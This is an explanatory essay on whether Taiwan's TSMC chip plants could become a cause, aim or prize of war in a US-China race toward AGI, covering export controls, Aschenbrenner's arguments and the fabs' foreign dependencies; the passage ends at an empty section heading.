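# Taiwan's chip plants as a war prize in a race to AGI

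## Why do Taiwan's chip plants matter to AI and to the dispute over Taiwan?

Taiwan is a self-governing island off the coast of China, which claims it as its own territory. It is also where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the processors that train and run advanced AI systems. Some writers argue that if the first country to build a sufficiently capable AI gains power over all the others, and building it takes chips that come mainly from Taiwan, then the island's chip plants may be worth fighting for. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this idea to a wide audience in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", and later writers made it explicit.

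The argument depends on what "sufficiently capable" means, and writers use several terms for it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to overpower its rivals, including their nuclear forces. A country could have AGI a year before anyone else and still have no decisive advantage, because its rivals would still have their nuclear missiles. American officials have recently used these terms loosely. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a November 2026 chip rule in which the Commerce Department used "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" to mean the ordinary AI processors in today's data centres.

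### How an AI chip comes to exist

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on other companies' factories to make theirs. The industry calls companies like Nvidia "fabless", and calls a company that makes chips to its customers' designs a foundry. The venture investor Toews (2023), in *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, traces the split between design and manufacturing to the 1980s. Before then, firms such as Texas Instruments designed and made their own chips.

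The design goes to TSMC, whose main chip factories, or fabs, stand on Taiwan's west coast about 110 miles from the mainland. Machines there project the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon (a wafer), and others etch the pattern in and deposit new material, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that can print with it. Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply other tools on the line. Each generation of the process is named in nanometres, but the name does not give the size of every feature on the chip, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their main AI chips onto the same TSMC process, the 3-nanometre N3, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else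 off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

The processor still needs very fast memory beside it. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make this high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one working unit, usually through a TSMC process called CoWoS for AI chips. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives rough estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. Buyers would therefore notice a halt after about four months if only the wafer lines stopped, or about two months if packaging stopped too.

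The finished chip goes into a server in a data centre, where it adds to its owner's compute, the processing power available for training and running AI systems. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. These chips would keep running through a war in the Taiwan Strait, at least where the war did not reach them, but a halt at the plants would cut off the supply of new ones.

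Cost is the main reason so much advanced chipmaking ended up with TSMC. Toews reports that a single TSMC site, Fab 18, cost $20 billion. A foundry with more customers can spread that cost over more wafers, and it learns faster how to get more working chips from each one. GlobalFoundries, backed by an Abu Dhabi state fund, spent billions trying to keep up, then gave up on leading-edge chips in 2018.

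### What TSMC's market shares measure

People often confuse the different percentages quoted for TSMC. The most recent is 72.5%, a figure from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It is TSMC's share of the money that customers paid contract chipmakers in the second quarter of 2026 for chips of every kind, including cheap ones for household appliances. Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Advanced wafers sell for far more than older ones, so TSMC's share of the number of wafers must be lower.

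Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes, the newest generations of the process. That figure includes phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI gives no percentage but writes that TSMC fabricates "nearly all" of the leading-edge ones, primarily in Taiwan. The Edge Singapore (2026) gives a figure of 96% of all AI chip manufacturing, but this should carry less weight because it could refer to chips, wafers or dollars. In packaging, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would hold 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2026, and Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC King of Data Center AI* repeats that figure.

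All of these shares are for TSMC as a company. Taiwan's share is somewhat smaller because TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona. Other firms can also make the newest generation of chips. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, though, and making AI chips by the million is a different job. Nearly all AI chips in 2026 come from TSMC, but it would be an overstatement to say that only TSMC can make them.

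### The dispute over Taiwan

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 until 1945, when the Republic of China, then the government of all China, took it over. That government lost the civil war to the Communists and retreated to the island in 1949. The People's Republic, which the Communists founded on the mainland that year, has never governed Taiwan but regards it as a province that must return. Taiwan has since become a democracy with its own army and currency. Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification, but its 2005 Anti-Secession Law also allows "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out, and Beijing alone would judge when that had happened.

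The United States has recognised Beijing as the government of China since 1979. It acknowledges the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, passed the same year, Washington supplies the island with defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on Taiwan, but the Act does not promise that it will fight. American presidents have mostly left that question open on purpose, so that Beijing has to reckon with American intervention but Taipei cannot count on it after declaring independence. This policy is called strategic ambiguity. Joe Biden said more than once that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his staff said that the policy had not changed. When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said, by the Chinese account, that Washington "does not support" Taiwan independence.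 That is the old wording, and Beijing has long wanted the stronger word "opposes", as Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* points out. Taiwanese shares still fell 4.4% that day.

### The American export controls

China's main reason to covet TSMC's plants is that it can't buy whatever it likes from them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and the tools for making them. The restrictions cover chips from Taiwan because TSMC makes them with American tools and software. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, but BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted most of those a year later.

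In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. In January 2025 it issued a rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry such as TSMC must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it comes through an approved designer or packager, or the foundry can otherwise show that the chip falls below the limits.

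The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the policy. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for shipments from the United States to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the sale will delay no American order and that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from American customers. It also limits shipments of a product to China to half the volume that goes to users in the United States. Officials in Washington thus already treat a place on TSMC's production line as something one country gets at another's expense. Nvidia also gives the American government a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The presumption of denial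 remains for Nvidia's stronger chips.

Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting computing power on restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to limit this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing. The law-firm summary in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. That is about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule, a small cluster by the standards of 2026. BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be smuggled onward, with an exception for many American-owned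 users. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. It is hard to tell how strict it will be, because BIS will judge the data-centre applications case by case and has not published the criteria.

Chipmaking tools have been restricted separately, because the most important ones are Dutch. Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to the best machines of the previous type, which use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese firms bought many of the models that were still allowed and now use them to make some AI chips. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would block most of those sales too and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. In early December 2026 Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not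 all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

### The silicon shield

People in Taiwan and abroad described the chip plants as a protection against war long before anyone called them a reason for one. The journalist Craig Addison used the phrase "silicon shield" in print in 2000 and as the title of a book the following year. In Toews's modern version of the argument, China needs Taiwanese chips for its own economy and would wreck its supply by invading. The rest of the world needs them too, so the United States and others would go to great lengths to defend the island, and Beijing knows it. Toews cites a US National Security Council estimate that a war would cost the world economy more than $1 trillion a year from lost chip production alone.

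The export controls weaken the Chinese half of the shield argument, because a country that cannot freely buy TSMC's best AI chips has less to lose if their production stops, although it would still lose many ordinary chips. New plants in America may in time weaken the American half, and for that reason TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has warned of a "hollowing out" of Taiwan's industry. The shield and war-prize arguments both assume that the plants are very hard to replace, but they differ over what Beijing would conclude from that.

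### Cause, aim and prize

Calling the plants "worth fighting for" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. A cause of war leads a state to fight when it otherwise wouldn't, or to fight sooner. A war aim is what the state fights to gain, and it shapes how the state plans its campaign. A prize is what the winner gets, whether or not anyone fought for it.

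The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941. The embargo helped lead Japan to go to war that December, and one of Japan's war aims was to take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Germany's rocket engineers were a prize rather than a war aim, because the Americans and the Soviets raced to collect them in 1945 but had not entered the war to get them.

We can tell whether the chip plants are a cause, an aim or a prize of a war by imagining Taiwan without them. If Beijing would then leave Taiwan alone, or wait another ten years, the plants are a cause. If it would attack at the same time but with a different plan, because it no longer had plants to spare or destroy, they are an aim. If the decision and the plan would stay the same and Beijing would only gain less from winning, they are a prize. A Chinese general's remark that TSMC would be good to own is evidence that the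 plants are a prize, but very little evidence that they are a cause.

Beijing would claim Taiwan even without the chip plants. The Communist Party had already been claiming the island for almost four decades when Chang founded TSMC in 1987. Toews, who thinks the chips matter enormously, grants that the Party sees Taiwan as a lost province "irrespective of chips". The plants therefore did not start the dispute, but they could still affect when Beijing acts on its claim and whether Washington fights to stop it.

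## How does the argument run, and what does it assume?

### What Aschenbrenner wrote about Taiwan

Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness in June 2024. Taiwan comes up near the end of a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail", which is mostly about why the United States has to reach superintelligence before China does. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to take over AI research, after which AI systems would improve their successors much faster than people can. This intelligence explosion, as he calls it, could turn roughly human-level AI into vastly superhuman AI within a year or two. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then work on weapons and robots, and he thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

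Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage such a lead gives. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided weapons and stealth, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided result, and could even overcome nuclear weapons. In his account, better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable them, and cheap interceptors would stop any remaining missiles.

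He also considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if the intelligence explosion is rapid. That condition matters for Taiwan because a state that interrupted its rival's chip supply for six months would gain a great deal if months decide the race, but much less if the leader needs years to pull away.

Aschenbrenner gives Taiwan itself only a few sentences. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party "views taking Taiwan as its destiny", and he notices an "eerie convergence" between forecasts of AGI and forecasts of when China will be ready to invade, both around 2027, though he puts a question mark after each date. He asks the reader to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. West Berlin was then an enclave inside communist East Germany, and American presidents threatened nuclear war to keep it. Aschenbrenner sees a real chance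 that the last stage of the race to AGI will play out "with the backdrop of world war".

So he implies that the fabs could become a war aim, but never says so. The uranium comparison makes little sense unless someone would fight over the uranium, but a "backdrop" is a war that happens for its own reasons while the race goes on. The matching dates don't connect the war to the race either. According to Erickson (2024), a scholar of the Chinese military, Xi Jinping has ordered the PLA to give him a full range of options against Taiwan by 2027, and nothing in that order depends on AI.

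In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview that came out on the same day as the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about the missing step. Taiwan is right off the Chinese coast, he said, the United States needs Taiwan's chips, and the worst outcome for Beijing is an American win, so he asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan or blow up a data centre in Arizona. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres. He said an invasion of Taiwan "looks appealing", but immediately qualified this by adding that someone could shut off the chipmaking machines remotely. Then he returned to the uranium in Berlin. This is the closest he came to making the argument outright, and even here he doubted that China could use what it captured.

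Patel answered with a story about real uranium. After the war, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted the United States to buy the rights to every uranium deposit in the world. He thought this was feasible because he didn't know how much uranium there was. The Soviet Union turned out to have huge deposits, and Aschenbrenner added that East Germany had some too. The story is a good reason to be careful with the comparison, since Groves thought uranium was scarcer than it was and the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years.

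### Who else makes the argument

In 2024, other prominent people called for America to win an AI race, without claiming that a government would fight over the fabs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that democracies should secure their supply chain and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in a July op-ed for an American-led coalition to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 report a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The commission also reports on Taiwan, but it does so every year, whatever is happening in AI. Someone can believe that the race is vital and the chips essential, and still expect both sides to compete through export controls, subsidies and spying.

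Taiwan is more prominent in texts from 2025. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for a national programme, lists chip fabrication and packaging in Taiwan, along with data-centre parts from China, among the supply chains that leave such a programme exposed to an adversary. It presents Taiwan as a security risk, but not as a war aim. The scenario "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, comes closer to presenting it as a war aim, because it raises a blockade or invasion of Taiwan as a possible Chinese response to falling behind.

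A reader commenting on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Kokotajlo's team for a new forecast of each side's compute, arguing that China could roughly match America's by depriving it of Taiwanese chips. That would probably take a while, because a blockade would not shut down the computing clusters already in America. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025.

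### Seven premises

Laid out in full, the argument that a state would fight over the fabs because of AGI goes like this:

1. **AGI is near.** It will arrive soon enough for governments to count on it when they decide about war.
2. **Compute decides who reaches it.** A country with much less compute can't make up for that with better ideas, stolen or its own.
3. **Taiwan's fabs decide who has compute.** No other source could replace them in time.
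4. **First place is decisive.** The winner can overpower its rivals, and they can't catch up afterwards.
5. **Force can change who controls or receives the chips.**
6. **Leaders believe all this**, and believe it early enough to act.
7. **The gain exceeds the cost of war**, and no cheaper method would achieve as much.

People dispute nearly all of these. Trent Kannegieter, in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), replied within two months that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), later found that models came close to the ceiling of a benchmark of hard questions about as soon as Aschenbrenner predicted. This supports his sense of the pace more than his date for AGI, because doing well on a benchmark is still far from automating AI research.

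Aschenbrenner only partly accepts that compute decides the race. He credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and told Patel that "compute is actually overrated". He also concedes that the Chinese leadership has not yet "woken up" to AGI, but expects that it will. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He thinks one or both governments could easily fail to recognize AGI's importance until it is too late, and points to America's slow reaction to Covid in early 2020, when the trend was already visible.

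The argument depends on what leaders believe, because they act on their beliefs whether or not these are true. Even if AGI is decades away or gives the winner no decisive advantage, Beijing could still attack if it expected to lose everything otherwise. If every claim about chips and AGI is correct but nobody in power believes it, no one goes to war over the fabs. Technical evidence about AI can therefore show whether such a war would be a mistake, but it can't by itself show whether the war is likely.

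The comparison of gain and cost also contains more than it seems to. Take a Chinese leader who wants to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. Call the chance of that happening p₀ without a war and p₁ with one, the harm to China if it happens L, and the cost of the war C. Ignoring everything else China might gain from the war, attacking is better than doing nothing only if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

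If the leader thinks that a war would cut America's chance from 50% to 40%, war is worthwhile only if American dominance (L) would be more than ten times as bad as the war (C). Believers in a decisive advantage can reply that L is enormous, since it may include the end of Communist Party rule, but C is also enormous if the war could turn nuclear. A large L is therefore not enough to justify war, and much depends on how far a war would change the odds. The leader also has to compare war with espionage, sabotage and building more fabs at home, all of which cost far less.

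### Capture, denial and protection

Writers often conflate three claims about who would fight and why. In the capture version, China attacks to take the fabs and use them. In the denial version, China attacks to cut off the United States' chip supply and doesn't care whether the fabs survive. In the protection version, the United States fights to stop China from taking the fabs or to keep its own supply open. The table shows what has to be true for each version.

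| Premise | Capture: China takes the fabs and uses them | Denial: China cuts off American supply | Protection: the United States defends the fabs or its supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Near, but far enough off for China to get the fabs running again first | Near, but far enough off for America to still need many new chips | Near enough to affect a decision to defend Taiwan |
| Compute decides who reaches it | Needed | Needed | Needed |
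| Taiwan's fabs decide who has compute | China can't make enough good chips at home | America can't get enough chips elsewhere | Either America can't replace the fabs, or China would gain a lot from them |
| First place is decisive | China would gain a decisive advantage by winning | America would gain one by winning | Either country would gain one by winning |
| Force can change who gets the chips | China has to take the plants in working order and run them | China has to stop production or shipping | American forces have to keep China out, and keep the plants working if supply is the aim |
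| Leaders believe all this | Chinese leaders | Chinese leaders | American leaders |
| The gain exceeds the cost | China's own chance of winning is worth a war | Delaying America is worth a war | Keeping the lead is worth fighting China |

Capture is the most demanding version, because Chinese forces would have to seize delicate factories without wrecking them and then find the staff, spare parts and materials to run them. Denial is much easier, since China would only have to damage the plants or keep ships away. But China would also gain less from it, because it would be no better at making chips than before.

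Protection explains why Washington might join a war over Taiwan, but usually not why one would begin. It also depends least on AGI, because the United States would have reasons to defend Taiwan without any AI race, including its economy's need for ordinary chips and its promises to other allies in Asia. If an American president did fight, it would be hard to tell whether AGI had influenced the decision.

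### Why the denial version is the hardest to dismiss

Ben Thompson, an analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades, makes the best case for the argument in his newsletter, Stratechery. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he considers why Beijing has held off from attacking Taiwan. One reason is that China's position relative to the United States improves every year, which favors waiting. Another is the silicon shield, China's own need for TSMC's chips. American chip restrictions have weakened that shield by pushing Chinese companies to manage with Huawei's processors and SMIC's plants, while the American AI industry has stayed completely dependent on TSMC. If the United States now looks likely to build AI that matters in war, waiting stops being prudent too.

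Thompson stated the conclusion more bluntly a year later in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026). If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he writes, China's best strategy would become "taking TSMC off of the board". Missiles could do this without an invasion. This is an argument for preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to face a stronger rival later.

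Thompson's case is stronger if we add a point from Aschenbrenner, who expects in a footnote to his chapter that states falling behind will be tempted to strike the leader's data centres before its lead becomes permanent. He doesn't mention fabs, but most of the data centres that matter are in the United States, and bombing them would invite the nuclear retaliation he described to Patel. TSMC's main fabs are just across the strait from the mainland, on an island that Beijing considers its own and that Washington has had no treaty obligation to defend since 1980. A Chinese planner could reasonably see the fabs as the safer target, although hitting them would take longer to have an effect.

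Beijing already wants Taiwan for other reasons, so the fear of American AI would not have to justify a war by itself. If China's leaders already thought an invasion was nearly worthwhile, a modest extra gain from hurting the American AI industry could be enough to make them invade, or invade sooner. The chip plants would then be a cause of the war's timing, though not its main purpose.

Aschenbrenner expects an American lead to have almost the opposite effect. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China a deal in which America shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promises not to interfere in Chinese affairs, while China accepts limits on dangerous AI. He thinks Beijing would negotiate because it would know that it couldn't win, and he presents the deal as a way to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. The weak point is whether America's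 promise would be credible, as Patel wondered. The more decisive the American advantage, the less China could do if Washington later broke its word, so Beijing might prefer to act while it still could. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related point about racing in general in their 2025 paper "The Manhattan Trap".

The same reasoning divides people over export controls. Amodei and Thompson both take seriously the idea that AI could bring military dominance, but they disagree about selling chips to China. Amodei, who worries more about what China would do with the chips, has compared selling it Nvidia's H200s to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson worries more about what China would do if it were cut off. He wants the United States to sell it H200s and let Huawei order from TSMC, so that China has something to lose if the fabs stop. He would also make the ban on chipmaking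 equipment much stricter, to keep China from replacing TSMC.

Two things weaken Thompson's case as evidence for an AGI war. He doesn't say when the United States would have enough chips installed to reach AGI without Taiwan, and an attack after that would come too late to prevent what China feared. He also points out that TSMC makes a large share of the older, simpler chips in cars and appliances, which America could hardly replace. An enemy that wanted to hurt the American economy would have a reason to attack TSMC even if AGI were impossible.

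### Claims in Aschenbrenner's chapter that lower the value of the fabs

In "The Free World Must Prevail," Aschenbrenner warns Americans that China can compete. He argues that China can do without the best chips, that electric power matters more than chips, and that China can steal what it can't develop. If he is right, it is less obvious why anyone would fight for TSMC.

**Older chips are good enough.** Chinese companies could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process in 2024, and Aschenbrenner writes that "7nm is enough!" Nvidia's A100, the chip behind GPT-4, was made on a process of that generation. He estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave a half to a third of the performance for the money of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He doesn't think this matters much, because making the processor accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges for it, and processors make up only 50 to 60% of the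 cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the cost of making the processor would add at most about 6% to the cost of the data centre.

This weakens the capture version, since a country that can make adequate chips at home has little reason to fight for better ones. A defender of that version could reply that China may still be unable to make enough of them. Aschenbrenner calls it "a critical open question" how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, and TSMC's plants would be worth taking if the answer is too few. The denial version gets stronger if older chips are enough, because China could then destroy TSMC's plants and keep making chips in its own, while American companies lost their main supplier.

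**Aschenbrenner expects a shortage of power to hold back the largest training clusters more than any shortage of chips.** These clusters will need up to 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. In a companion chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimates that AI chips took up less than 10% of TSMC's advanced production in 2024. A full year of TSMC's output would be enough for a single trillion-dollar cluster. If he is right, extra chips from captured fabs would be of little use to a country that couldn't power them.

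By 2026, chips seemed to be a tighter limit than power. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors early in the year that the companies building data centres had planned their power supply five or six years ahead and now wanted him to fix the shortage of silicon (Stratechery). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also found that company leaders consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck (CNAS, 2026). Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with being right about power, citing waits of up to six years for large gas turbines. Those waits show that power is hard to add, but not that it runs out before chips do. The companies are in a better position to know which shortage is delaying them, so Aschenbrenner was probably wrong that power would be the tighter limit in 2026, which would make TSMC more valuable than he thought.

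His own projections support the same conclusion for later years. He expected the AI industry to need about a quarter of TSMC's 2024 capacity for advanced chips by 2026, all of it by 2028 and four times as much by 2030. The claim that power runs short first is mainly about the largest single clusters, whereas these figures cover every AI chip in the world. There is also a simpler reply for the denial version. A country with more chips than power could lose some of its chip supply and still have enough chips to use all its power, but losing nearly all of that supply would leave it short. Shutting down TSMC would therefore make chips the limit, whatever the limit had been before.

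**China could steal the finished model.** Aschenbrenner thinks security at American AI companies is so poor that China could steal their algorithms and even a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are all one needs to run a copy. China could then skip the training and use the stolen model to start its own intelligence explosion. Such spying would cost a tiny fraction of what a war over Taiwan would, and it would deliver the AI itself rather than a plant that makes chips for it.

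A stolen model still needs chips to run on. Aschenbrenner tells Patel that if one country had 100 million automated researchers, a rival with a third as much compute could still do a great deal with 33 million. So theft reduces how much compute China needs, but not to zero. It may also make compute matter more in the race with America, because two countries running the same model would differ mainly in how many copies they could run and how fast. Mowshowitz observes that if China can steal the weights, it is pointless for America to go faster on software until it stops the theft, but America can still pull ahead on hardware.

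Aschenbrenner's main recommendation is to lock down the American labs to make this theft impossible. If the United States managed it, China would lose its easiest way of catching up and have to rely on its own research and chips. Cutting off America's chip supply would then look more attractive than it does while the labs are easy to steal from.

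## Could China capture the plants and make them work?

In 2021 Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, told the Financial Times that the United States would go from two generations ahead in chips to perhaps two behind if China seized Taiwan, which lies 110 miles from its coast. He assumed that whoever holds the island also gets its chip industry. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, disagreed with him in 2022, arguing that TSMC would be a "hollow prize" because the United States and its allies control too many of the things a fab needs.

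The argument that China would go to war to capture the plants holds only if Defense Priorities is wrong about whether China could make them work. The plants would need supplies from countries that had just seen China conquer a democracy and might refuse to provide them.

### What a fab needs from outside

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months in an advanced fab, and a fault at one step can ruin all the earlier work. The table lists the main things a fab needs to keep running. Its times are rough estimates because only the companies know how large their stocks are.

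| Input | Who controls it | How soon its loss would stop production |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Taiwan's state power company, which depends on imported fuel | At once |
| TSMC's own staff | The staff themselves, more than 70,000 people | Within about a day |
| Service and parts for EUV machines | ASML and its suppliers, mostly in Europe and the United States | Machine by machine, over weeks or a few months |
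| Service and parts for other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Months, sooner for some tools |
| Photoresists and special chemicals | A few firms, mostly Japanese | When stocks run out, probably within a few months |
| Gases | Many firms, some of them Chinese | Probably not for long |
| Masks | TSMC makes most of its own, with foreign tools and materials | Existing chips could continue, but new ones could not start |
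| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | No effect on chips already in production |
| Customers' designs | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | No immediate effect, but the products would soon be out of date |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Finished AI chips would stop within weeks, though processors would not |

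Cutting the power is the quickest way to stop a fab. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its stocks of liquefied gas last less than two weeks. China could bring in fuel once it had won, so shortages would mainly be a problem during the fighting, but even a short power cut does lasting harm. In February 2021 a winter storm forced Samsung to shut its plant in Austin, Texas. Samsung had some warning, its engineers were on site and its suppliers were eager to help, but it still needed about six weeks to get back to normal. Defense Priorities quotes a gloomier 2021 forecast for Taiwan from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that uncontrolled shutdowns would damage equipment that takes "months or years" to repair or replace.

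TSMC's fabs in Taiwan recovered quickly from the strong earthquake of April 2024, with more than 70% of their tools running again within ten hours. But TSMC had its own staff, a working power grid and all its suppliers, and an occupying army would have to do without most of these.

The EUV machines would probably fail first. Each one makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the tin slowly dirties the mirror that collects the light. Engineers constantly have to clean or replace parts. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, write that these machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. TSMC's own staff could do much of that work, but they would still need parts from ASML, which no other company makes.

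TSMC depends nearly as heavily on American toolmakers for the rest of the line. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* cites the historian Chris Miller, who calls the machines that deposit thin layers and find tiny defects irreplaceable. When Washington blacklisted the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, American engineers left its new plant within days, and by early 2019 the company was preparing to halt production. American engineers also left China's Yangtze Memory in October 2022, but it kept its plant running and later expanded it. Yangtze Memory had a working production line and experienced staff, as a captured TSMC might, but it didn't depend on EUV. Losing American service would therefore probably degrade TSMC's older lines gradually, over months or years.

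Chemicals are somewhere in between. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, goes bad after some months, so nobody can store enough for a long embargo. An occupier couldn't easily switch to another brand either. In early 2019 one bad batch spoiled so many wafers at TSMC that the company cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million. Cutting off gases would put much less pressure on an occupier. Ukraine made about half the world's chip-grade neon until the Russian invasion of 2022 shut its main producers. Chipmakers got by on stocks and new suppliers, including Chinese ones.

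Design software and customers' designs matter less in the first year than people often suppose. The masks for Nvidia's current processors are in Taiwan, and an occupier that ignored Nvidia's rights could keep using them. But it would not get Nvidia's next design, and the finished processors need memory that Taiwan doesn't make.

Defense Priorities cites an industry study that found at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region dominates, most of them in the United States or allied countries. The number alone is weak evidence that China couldn't run the plants, because it could replace some of these suppliers and do without others for a while. But China can't replace ASML, and that is enough to keep the plants from making the newest chips.

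### Shutting the machines down from abroad

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would make its factories inoperable, as Collins and Erickson (2023) recount in *Silicon Hegemon*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute. He said the plants depend on a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Liu had an obvious interest in saying this, since TSMC is safer if Beijing believes it, but his claim fits what is known about the machines.

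On 21 May 2024, two weeks before Aschenbrenner told Patel that someone could switch the machines off remotely, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could do this. It also reported that American officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese what would happen to the machines in an attack. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a version of the same story, adds that the Netherlands has run simulations. All of this comes from unnamed people. ASML and TSMC have not explained in public how the shut-off works or whether anyone could reverse it.

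A remote command to disable the machines might also fail to reach them, because Chinese forces would probably cut Taiwan's undersea cables early in an invasion, and an occupier could disconnect the fabs from the internet. TSMC's staff could still disable the machines by hand if they had time. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris 2021) reports a claim from a Chinese analyst with contacts in the Chinese navy that the PLA aims to complete an invasion in 14 hours, before American and Japanese forces could respond. Most military analysts expect an invasion to take far longer, but a surprise landing near Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, could reach a few fabs before anyone ordered the machines disabled.

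Even if the remote shut-off failed, China couldn't keep the machines running for long, because they would soon need parts that only ASML can provide. The shut-off would mostly stop them weeks or months sooner. It wouldn't prevent Chinese engineers from taking the machines apart to study them.

### Should Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself?

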